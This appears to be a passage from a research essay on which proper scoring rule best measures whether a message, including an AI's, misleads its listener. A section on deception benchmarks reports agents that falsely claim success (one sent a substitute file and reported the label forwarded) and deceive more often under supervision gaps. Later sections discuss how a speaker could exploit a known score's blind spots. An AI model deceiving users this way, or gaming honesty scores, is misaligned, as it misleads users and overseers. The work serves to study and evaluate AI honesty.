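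The logarithmic and Brier rules can have different effects because training compares a few sampled forecasts and reinforces those with a lower penalty than the group's average. Suppose an event happened and the model had produced forecasts of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Their logarithmic penalties are 4.61, 2.30 and 0.69, with an average of 2.53, so training makes the forecast of 0.1 more likely. Their Brier penalties are 0.98, 0.81 and 0.25, with an average of 0.68, so training makes the same forecast less likely. With unlimited data and perfect optimization, both rules would produce the same forecasts, but 200 training steps fall far short of those conditions.

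The gap of 0.0005 between the two best Brier scores is too small to mean much. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times with each of these two rules, the logarithmic rule did slightly better even on the Brier score, at 0.1651 against 0.1662. It also remained better on the logarithmic score and calibration error. A statistical model of the errors showed a more stable difference between the rules. Training with the Brier rule made forecasts more informative about the outcome, while training with the logarithmic rule reduced random variation between forecasts.

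Calibration error alone would be a poor guide here. About 28.5% of the test events happened, so a forecaster who always said 28.5% would have had no calibration error. That forecaster would have had a Brier score of 0.204 and a logarithmic score of 0.598, both worse than the untrained model's.

Turtel and colleagues list several limits. They used one model, one set of questions and one training run for most of the scores, and did not tune the settings separately for each. The version with the longest outputs produced about seven times as much text as the one with the shortest, so the amounts of computation differed. They also clipped all probabilities to the range 0.001 to 0.999, which weakens the logarithmic rule where it differs most from the others.

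The experiment also has no listener, which matters more for misleading messages. A forecast's score is also the listener's score only if the listener adopts the forecast unchanged. A listener who takes "10%" to mean "it won't happen" has a different credence, and training a model on forecasts alone doesn't reward it for preventing that. Comparing several proper scores in a setup like that of Band and colleagues, where the reward depends on the listener's forecast, would test their effect on messages more directly.

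### Benchmarks that use categories

The largest recent tests of deception do not score beliefs. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives AI agents everyday tasks, such as handling email and returning purchases, and compares the agents' reports with a log of what happened. A language model then sorts misleading reports into *falsification* (an explicit false claim), *concealment* (leaving out something the agent knew and should have disclosed) and *equivocation* (evasive wording about a known problem). In one case, an agent couldn't forward an unreadable return label, so it wrote its own text file, sent it under the original filename and reported success. It scored higher on task completion than an agent that admitted the failure.

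In *DecepEval*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a single yes-or-no label to mark each run as deceptive or not. They test agents on 1,532 pairs of tasks, and one task in each pair adds a temptation, such as a threatened penalty or a gap in supervision. In long tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol was deceptive in 1.5% of runs without the temptation and 47.8% with it. A model judged the runs, and its labels matched the majority view of human annotators in 97 of 100 sampled cases.

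Labels don't require a simulated listener, and anyone can check the evidence for them against the log. They can also identify a lie that nobody believed, which is still misconduct. An operator deciding whether to trust an agent with a task may find the frequency of false reports the most useful figure.

But labeling a message as misleading still requires a judgment about how much it misleads. Zhang and colleagues count only reports that "materially" mislead the user. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), which studies how groups of language models lose facts in discussion, asks a judge whether the surviving facts would give readers a "significantly" incorrect understanding. The judge has to decide what counts as significant without a stated measure. Differences in tasks and definitions can produce very different results for the same system. Claude Opus 5 had no deceptive runs among those the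 AgentDecept judge could decide, but its deception rate in DecepEval's long tasks was 58% even without a temptation.

A rate also gives every deceptive run the same weight. Suppose two agents each handle 100 email cleanups, and a user starts each with a credence of 0.5 that some messages remain. Agent A falsely reports complete success twice, and each time the user's credence in the truth falls to 0.02. Agent B uses evasive wording 15 times, and the credence falls to 0.4. If the other runs mislead nobody, the total increases in inaccuracy are:

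| Agent | Deceptive runs | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +2.84 | +6.44 | +1.37 |
| B | 15 | +3.30 | +3.35 | +2.29 |

Agent A misleads less according to the deception rate, the Brier rule and the spherical rule, but almost twice as much according to the logarithmic rule. A benchmark that records only labels, and not the users' credences, can't show this difference.

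## Whether any one measure deserves priority

Each standard measure gives odd verdicts in some cases. A single measure that was right for every purpose would make things simpler, but statisticians have not looked hard for one. *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (2025) remarks that researchers have written a great deal about what proper scores look like and very little about how to choose one. Philosophers have tried harder, by stating a condition that a good measure ought to meet and then proving that only one measure meets it. The proofs hold, but some conditions lead to the logarithmic rule and others to the Brier rule, so the dispute is about which conditions to accept.

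### Scoring only the truth

*Locality* requires a person's inaccuracy to depend only on their credence in the true option. The theorem of Shuford and colleagues, that only the logarithmic rule and its multiples are both proper and local when there are three or more options, has a short proof. Suppose inaccuracy is $f(x)$ when the credence in the true option is $x$, and that $f$ is smooth. People with credences $p$ expect to do best by keeping them, so moving a tiny amount of credence from option 2 to option 1 must leave their expected inaccuracy almost unchanged. That requires

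$$p_1 f'(p_1) = p_2 f'(p_2).$$

When there is a third option, $p_1$ and $p_2$ can vary independently because the third probability makes up the rest, so $x f'(x)$ must be constant. The only functions with this property are those of the form $f(x) = k \log x + c$, where $k$ and $c$ are constants.

With two options, every rule is local, because the credence in the true option fixes the other one. Since $p_2 = 1-p_1$, the equation only relates each credence to its complement. McCutcheon even gives a strictly proper two-option rule that jumps at 1/3 and 2/3.

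Locality implies that a message misleads exactly when it lowers the listener's credence in the truth. Douven's *Scoring in Context* describes a three-candidate election that the third candidate wins. Frank's credences in the candidates are (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), and David's are (0.1, 0.5, 0.4). A message that moved a listener from Frank's credences to David's would raise Brier inaccuracy from 0.54 to 0.62 and spherical inaccuracy from 0.31 to 0.38, but logarithmic inaccuracy would stay at 0.92.

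Besides Amy's complaint about the die that nobody rolled, McCutcheon defends locality with arguments about information and evidence. In the first, someone trying to guess a number from 1 to 1,024 can halve the candidates with each question, which doubles their credence in the right number and gives them one bit. With logarithms to base 2, inaccuracy is the number of bits still missing, so a misleading message leaves the listener with more to learn. The argument about evidence is that an outcome that occurs supports whichever forecast gave it the higher probability, however the forecasts divided the rest. If accuracy is to follow this support, it has to be local.

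The logarithmic rule also avoids some arbitrary choices about which questions to score. Suppose you have a credence of 1/2 in rain in New York and 1/2 in rain in Tokyo, and you treat the cities as independent. A forecast changes these credences to 1/3 and 4/5, and it rains in both cities. In this example from McCutcheon, your total Brier inaccuracy falls from 1.00 to 0.97 if we score each city separately, but rises from 0.75 to 0.84 if we score the four combinations together. Logarithmic inaccuracy falls from 1.39 to 1.32 either way, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

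Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, makes a similar point about forecasts of continuous quantities. Re-expressing the quantity, for example in gallons per mile instead of miles per gallon, can change which of two forecasts scores better under a non-local rule, but not under the logarithmic rule. Du concludes that evaluators should always include the logarithmic score, but not that they should use it alone.

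Locality is harder to defend when some false answers are near misses. Douven reuses the same credences for a student's exam grade, which can be A, B or C, and supposes the student gets a C. David put 0.5 on B and 0.1 on A, while a third colleague, Emma, put 0.1 on B and 0.5 on A. David seems to have done better, but he and Emma get the same score on the logarithmic rule and also on the Brier rule.

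Douven tries a version of the Brier rule that weights each false option by its distance from the truth, and proves that every such rule is improper. For grades, we can avoid this problem along the lines Dunn recommends, by scoring "Is it an A?" and "Is it at least a B?" as separate questions and adding the results. The Brier totals are then 0.74 for David, 0.90 for Frank and 1.22 for Emma. The combined rule is still strictly proper, but it isn't local.

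*Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) relaxes locality by letting the score also depend on the credences in options that neighbor the true one. This allows other proper rules, including mixtures of the logarithmic score with scores that depend only on the ratios between credences. So the case for locality is strong where the false options are on a par, as Dick and Harry are, but not every sensible measure has to be local.

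### Symmetry and the Brier rule

Selten's argument for the Brier rule requires that the rule be symmetric and strictly proper, and that the score stay the same when we reorder the options or add one with zero probability. The logarithmic rule meets all of these requirements except symmetry, so only symmetry excludes it. Selten defends symmetry by imagining two theories, one of which is right, though we don't know which. He argues that the wrong theory's distance from the truth shouldn't depend on which of the two is wrong.

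Symmetry is harder to justify for messages. Suppose one guide thinks there is an 11% chance that a mushroom is poisonous and leaves a hiker with a credence of 1%. Another guide thinks the chance is 1% and leaves a hiker with 11%. Symmetry requires us to count these failures as equally large, and the Brier divergence is 0.02 for both. The benchmark-first KL is 0.17 for the first guide and 0.08 for the second. Selten's argument is about fairness between theories of equal standing, but in a test of honesty we know whose credences are the standard, so the argument gives us no reason to treat understating a danger the same as overstating it.

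McCutcheon gives another argument against symmetry. Suppose Ana has a credence of 1/2 in an event whose true chance is 1/4, and Ben has a credence of 1/4 in an unrelated event whose true chance is 1/2. Their Brier divergences from the true chances are equal, at 0.125. If each also has the correct credence in the other's event, and we score them on the four combinations of outcomes, Ana's divergence is 0.063 and Ben's is 0.078. Ben now counts as less accurate than Ana, even though each has only added a correct credence. Under KL, their divergences are unequal from the start (0.131 for Ana and 0.144 for Ben), and adding the correct credences doesn't change them.

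The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* sets out two further arguments for the Brier rule that start from distance, with objections to both. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010) require inaccuracy to increase with the straight-line distance between a person's credences and the truth. Together with their other conditions, this leaves only the Brier rule. But they give no reason to prefer straight-line distance. If we replace it with the sum of the absolute gaps, the same argument leads to absolute distance, which is improper. If exactly one of Tom, Dick and Harry is guilty, absolute distance even assigns less inaccuracy to someone who is certain that all three are innocent (1) than to someone who divides their credence evenly among them (4/3).

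D'Agostino and Sinigaglia (2010) require inaccuracy to be a sum over propositions of some function of the gap between credence and truth value. They also restrict how swapping two credences in one set can change its distance from another set. Roughly, the change may depend on how far apart the swapped credences are, but not on how high or low they are. Squared distance meets this condition because a swap changes it by twice the product of two gaps, one between the swapped credences and one between the corresponding credences in the other set.

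The Encyclopedia asks why we should compare credences by their differences and not by their ratios. If we use ratios throughout, the conditions allow the logarithmic rule. Park's dispute with Lewis and Fallis about points and proportions depended on the same choice, which the theorem doesn't settle. The simple logarithmic rule can't support the argument that credences should obey the laws of probability, but we don't need that argument to judge messages, because we already assume that the listener's credences add up to 1.

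*Précis of Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (Pettigrew 2018) uses an example to explain why Pettigrew's 2016 book adopted symmetry. Phil has a credence of 0.9 in a claim and 0.2 in its negation. Under the summed logarithmic rule, some other credences are more accurate than Phil's whether or not the claim is true. The same holds under the summed spherical rule, but no single alternative is more accurate under both rules whether or not the claim is true. Pettigrew therefore needs to settle on one rule to say that some particular credences would certainly have been better, and symmetry leaves only the Brier rule.

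The difficulty doesn't arise for messages, because we only compare the listener's credences before and after hearing them. In later work with Williams, Pettigrew replaced the 2016 conditions with weaker ones, which allow every continuous, strictly proper rule that adds up scores over propositions.

Joyce recommends the Brier rule for many contexts that concern accuracy alone, but allows that other contexts may call for other rules. He favors it partly because its score can be split into two parts, as Murphy showed. One part measures whether, for example, three quarters of the claims with a credence of 0.75 are true, and the other measures how well the credences sort truths from falsehoods. Joyce's argument for the laws of probability requires only that one rule is correct in each context.

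Joyce also discusses a condition that counts against the spherical rule. Suppose a listener has a credence of 0.1 in the truth, and a random rumor is equally likely to raise or lower it by 0.01. On average, the rumor slightly increases Brier and logarithmic inaccuracy but slightly reduces spherical inaccuracy. Joyce treats the condition as optional, partly because listeners who don't know the truth will expect the rumor to increase their inaccuracy under any strictly proper rule. Still, it is awkward for a measure of misleading to count random noise as an improvement on average.

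### Merging the false suspects

An argument from information theory supports the logarithmic rule. Merging several options into one discards detail, so it seems that this should never move two sets of credences further apart. The general version of this requirement, which information theorists call *data processing*, is that no relabeling of the options, even a random one, may increase a divergence.

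Jiao and colleagues prove their theorem from a weaker requirement called *sufficiency*, which applies only to relabelings that lose no information about which of the two distributions an option was drawn from. Merging two options loses no such information if their credences have the same ratio in both distributions, or if one distribution gives both options zero. With three or more options, KL divergence and its multiples are the only Bregman divergences that meet the requirement.

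The case of Tom, Dick and Harry shows how the Brier rule violates it. Tom is guilty, and Harry's alibi moves the detective from (1/7, 3/7, 3/7) to (1/4, 3/4, 0). If we merge Dick and Harry into "not Tom", the detective's credences move from (1/7, 6/7) to (1/4, 3/4):

| Rule | Three suspects | Tom or not Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1.10 to 1.13 | 1.47 to 1.13 |
| Logarithmic | 1.95 to 1.39 | 1.95 to 1.39 |
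| Spherical | 0.77 to 0.68 | 0.84 to 0.68 |

The detective has the same beliefs in both columns, yet under the Brier rule the alibi misled in the first and helped in the second. Under the spherical rule, the result is the same in both columns, but this rule also violates the requirement, since merging raises the detective's initial inaccuracy from 0.77 to 0.84.

The theorem needs both of its conditions. Absolute distance and Jensen-Shannon divergence never increase when we merge options, but no strictly proper score produces them. With only two options, swapping their names is the only relabeling that loses no information, so any divergence that treats the options alike is unchanged by it. In that case, the Brier divergence also passes the stronger data processing test.

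This argument is not fully independent of locality, because sufficiency implies locality when the truth is the benchmark. In that case, we can merge the false options, or redistribute the credence among them, without losing any information that separates the listener's credences from certainty of the truth. Sufficiency therefore makes the distance depend only on the credence in the true option. Anyone who thinks it is worse to concentrate credence on one false option than to spread the same amount over several will reject both conditions.

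A defender of the Brier rule can say that "Who did it?" and "Did Tom do it?" are different questions, and that a detective who has to decide whom to arrest has reason to care that Dick's probability is now 3/4. That is a fair answer, but it means that whoever draws up the list of suspects can affect whether the message counts as misleading. An evaluator who uses the Brier rule therefore needs to fix the list before seeing the message.

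### Uncertain news

A debate about updating gives the logarithmic rule some further support. Conditionalization applies when the listener becomes certain of something, but many messages only make something more or less likely. For such cases, Richard Jeffrey's rule keeps the ratios between the probabilities of options that the evidence doesn't distinguish. Suppose the detective hears that Harry was probably abroad, and the credence in Harry drops from 3/7 to 1/7. By Jeffrey's rule, Tom rises to 3/14 and Dick to 9/14, so Dick is still three times as likely as Tom.

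Another approach is to set Harry's credence at 1/7 and choose the new credences that have the lowest expected inaccuracy, as calculated from the old ones. With the logarithmic rule, this gives the same answer as Jeffrey's rule. With the Brier rule, Tom and Dick get equal shares of the credence taken from Harry, ending at 2/7 and 4/7. Dick is then only twice as likely as Tom, although the news was about neither of them.

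McCutcheon recounts that Leitgeb and Pettigrew found a conflict between Jeffrey's rule and the Brier rule, and seemed more willing to give up Jeffrey's rule. Levinstein replied in 2012 that Jeffrey's rule is compatible with the logarithmic rule, but did not endorse the logarithmic rule. That caution seems right, because a listener can update by Jeffrey's rule while someone else grades the result with the Brier rule.

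McCutcheon goes further and regards the logarithmic rule as probably the only serious contender. A reader might object that these arguments don't support going that far, because most of them depend on locality. The logarithmic rule has the best case when the options are on a par and the question is whether the listener got closer to the true one. Its case weakens when near misses count or when someone will act on the false options.

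### The listener's decisions

By 2017, Levinstein was defending a different kind of answer, in which the threshold weights of the right score reflect the decisions the listener expects to face. *Proper Calibeating* states the connection between proper scores and decisions for any number of options. In any decision problem, credences can be scored by how well the action with the highest expected payoff under those credences turns out. This score is always proper, and every proper score arises in this way.

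On this view, no rule is right for everyone. Levinstein observes that a homeowner with a credence of 0.01 in a house fire will buy insurance that someone with a credence of 0.0001 might not. The logarithmic rule is roughly right for this decision because it separates such credences sharply. But it fits only down to a point, since the difference between one in a million and one in ten million doesn't affect what the homeowner does. The spherical rule fits better for decisions about umbrellas and picnics, where the threshold for acting is usually near 1/2. Some questions hardly matter, such as whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand.

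The choice of rule also affects which source of information a listener should prefer. In Levinstein's example, Alice has a credence of 0.5 that her team has won. One source would tell her who pitched, which would move her credence to 0.75 or 0.25. Another has a 20% chance of telling her the result and otherwise tells her nothing. Her expected Brier inaccuracy is lower with the first source (0.375 against 0.40), while her expected logarithmic inaccuracy is lower with the second (0.55 against 0.56). If she will bet only when her credence is above 0.9, the first source is no use to her.

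The practical view explains the disagreements among the rules better than the uniqueness theorems do, because it shows what each rule is good for. It has two weaknesses as an account of what makes a message misleading. People often want the truth about things they will never act on, and a speaker often doesn't know what the listener will do.

### An AI that speaks to strangers

An AI system that answers millions of people faces the second problem in an extreme form. Suppose its credence that a river meadow will flood tonight is 0.1, while visitors' credence is 0.25. The AI tells them the meadow will almost certainly stay dry, and their credence drops to 0.02. Like the earlier rain forecast, the message moves them past the AI's own credence. The Brier and spherical divergences from the AI's credence fall, but the benchmark-first KL rises.

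Some of the visitors are campers and some are picnickers. Moving to higher ground costs either of them 1 and keeps them safe. A flood would cost a camper 20 and a picnicker 5. These are their expected losses, calculated with the AI's credence of 0.1:

| Visitor | Moves if credence is above | Loss before the message | Loss after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camper | 0.05 | 1 | 2 |
| Picnicker | 0.20 | 1 | 0.5 |

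The message changes everyone's decision from moving to staying, which is a mistake for the campers and an improvement for the picnickers. It lowers the total expected loss by 50 when there are 100 campers and 300 picnickers, but raises it by 50 when there are 200 campers. An evaluator who fits the score to the audience as a whole could therefore approve the message on one night and reject it on another, even though the AI said and believed the same thing both times.

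*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasts for people whose decisions the forecaster doesn't know. It proves that a forecaster who does well on a single score, such as the Brier score, can still serve some of these people badly. Its test compares how a person does over a long series of events by following the forecasts with how they would do by relying every time on how often the event happens overall.

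To illustrate the result with the meadow, suppose the chance of a flood is 10% on three nights out of four and 70% on the fourth, so that floods happen on 25% of nights. The AI leaves visitors with a credence of 0.02 in a flood on the low-risk nights and 0.7 on the others. Their average Brier inaccuracy is 0.25, compared with 0.375 for someone whose credence is always 0.25. Their average logarithmic inaccuracy is also lower, at 0.46 compared with 0.56. The AI is therefore informative by both of these standard scores, yet campers who follow it lose 1.75 a night on average, while campers who ignore it and always move lose 1.

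Kleinberg and colleagues propose *U-calibration*, which measures forecasts by their worst result over all proper scores within a fixed range. A forecaster does well on it in the long run exactly when every kind of decision-maker who relies on the forecasts does well. Forecasts that match the observed frequencies guarantee this. With two possible outcomes, evaluators can estimate the worst result to within a factor of two by checking one threshold at a time. With more outcomes the problem is harder, and a forecaster can be well calibrated on each outcome separately and still do badly.

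This test is attractive for an AI with unknown listeners, but it can't replace a test of whether a message misled. It covers a series of forecasts, not a single message, and assumes that people take each forecast at face value. An AI that always gave the overall frequency would pass, even if it knew much more. The test also leaves out the logarithmic rule, whose penalties have no limit.

If the AI had said "10%" and both groups had believed it, the campers would have moved and the picnickers would have stayed, as the AI would have done in each group's place. A speaker who passes on their own credences exactly has a divergence of zero under every rule and doesn't need to know anyone's plans. The choice of measure matters only when a message doesn't convey those credences exactly.

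### Three policies for judging an AI's honesty

An evaluator could use one fixed score for everyone, fit the score to each listener's stakes, or call a message misleading only when all reasonable scores agree. These policies partly match three views Pettigrew distinguishes about what it means for several measures to be legitimate. One view is that a single measure is correct but we can't tell which. Another is that each person may choose, although Pettigrew doubts that anyone has to choose just one. The third is that the idea of accuracy is definite only where the measures agree.

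The table applies the policies to four messages. The benchmark for the flood message is the AI's credence. In the other three, option 1 is true, and Tom is option 1. "All agree" means that the three standard rules agree.

| Message | Fixed Brier | Fixed logarithmic | Fitted to stakes | All agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood: 0.25 to 0.02 | helps | misleads | misleads campers, helps picnickers | no |
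| Harry's alibi: (1/7, 3/7, 3/7) to (1/4, 3/4, 0) | misleads | helps | misleads a detective who arrests anyone above 0.7 | no |
| Framing Dick: (1/7, 3/7, 3/7) to (1/7, 6/7, 0) | misleads | no change | misleads the same detective | no |
| Spreading doubt: (0.4, 0.59, 0.01) to (0.32, 0.34, 0.34) | helps | misleads | misleads someone who acts on option 1 above 0.35 | no |

A fixed score makes systems comparable, and nobody can adjust it after seeing the result. But it misses harm to people whose decisions it gives little weight, and a speaker who knows the score can look for those gaps. Framing Dick carries no penalty under the logarithmic rule. Hiding rare dangers carries only a small penalty under the Brier rule, and a speaker can offset it by telling an ordinary truth, as the seller did by telling the less worried buyer about the garage.

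A score fitted to the listener's stakes counts the harm to the campers and the arrest of Dick. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* gives evaluators a simple way to include known stakes, by setting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to different values. That can work well for an AI that does one job for one operator. But for a general assistant, someone has to guess the stakes, and a speaker who can influence the guess will describe them as low.

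A score that covers only the decisions a listener expects to face also fails to penalize some lies. The picnicker's single threshold is 0.20, so the AI can leave them with a credence of 0.0001 or 0.19 without penalty. If they then decide to stay the night, a credence of 0.0001 puts them in danger. Knowing the listener's plans makes the score fairer, but it also lets a dishonest speaker work out how much it can mislead them without penalty.

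The third policy rarely condemns a message unfairly, and it still gives a verdict in some cases. When there are two possibilities and the truth is known, all strictly proper rules agree on whether a message is misleading. They can also agree on which of two advisers is better. In Levinstein's example, Alice trusts both Bob, who will report a credence of 0.6 or 0.4, and Carol, who will report 0.8 or 0.2. Under every strictly proper rule, she should prefer Carol.

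But if a message counts as misleading only when all reasonable scores agree that it is, none of the four messages in the table counts, not even the one that cuts the listener's credence in the truth by a fifth. A speaker can avoid being counted as misleading by confusing the listener, because the Brier rule penalizes credence in false options less when it is spread over more of them. If "all reasonable scores" means every strictly proper rule, a speaker can also lower a listener's slight overestimate of a danger to almost zero without the message counting as misleading, because some strictly proper rule will always score the new estimate as better.

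An evaluator could instead flag a message when either the Brier or the logarithmic rule counts it as misleading. That would flag all four messages and penalize both the seller's lie about the basement and the framing of Dick. It would also flag Harry's alibi, which is true and nearly doubles the detective's credence in Tom. That seems acceptable if a flag is only a reason to look more closely, but it would be wrong to treat it as a finding of dishonesty, since a speaker who reports a real alibi has done nothing dishonest.

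For routine tests of AI systems, a fixed score announced in advance is probably the best starting point, with a second fixed score to reveal the tradeoffs that the first allows. Where the stakes are known and high, as in medical advice, evaluators should also include the thresholds at which patients would act. Requiring every score to classify a message as misleading is a sensible standard for a public accusation, but it would be a poor target for training, because a model could avoid that classification while misleading people in any way that at least one score tolerates.
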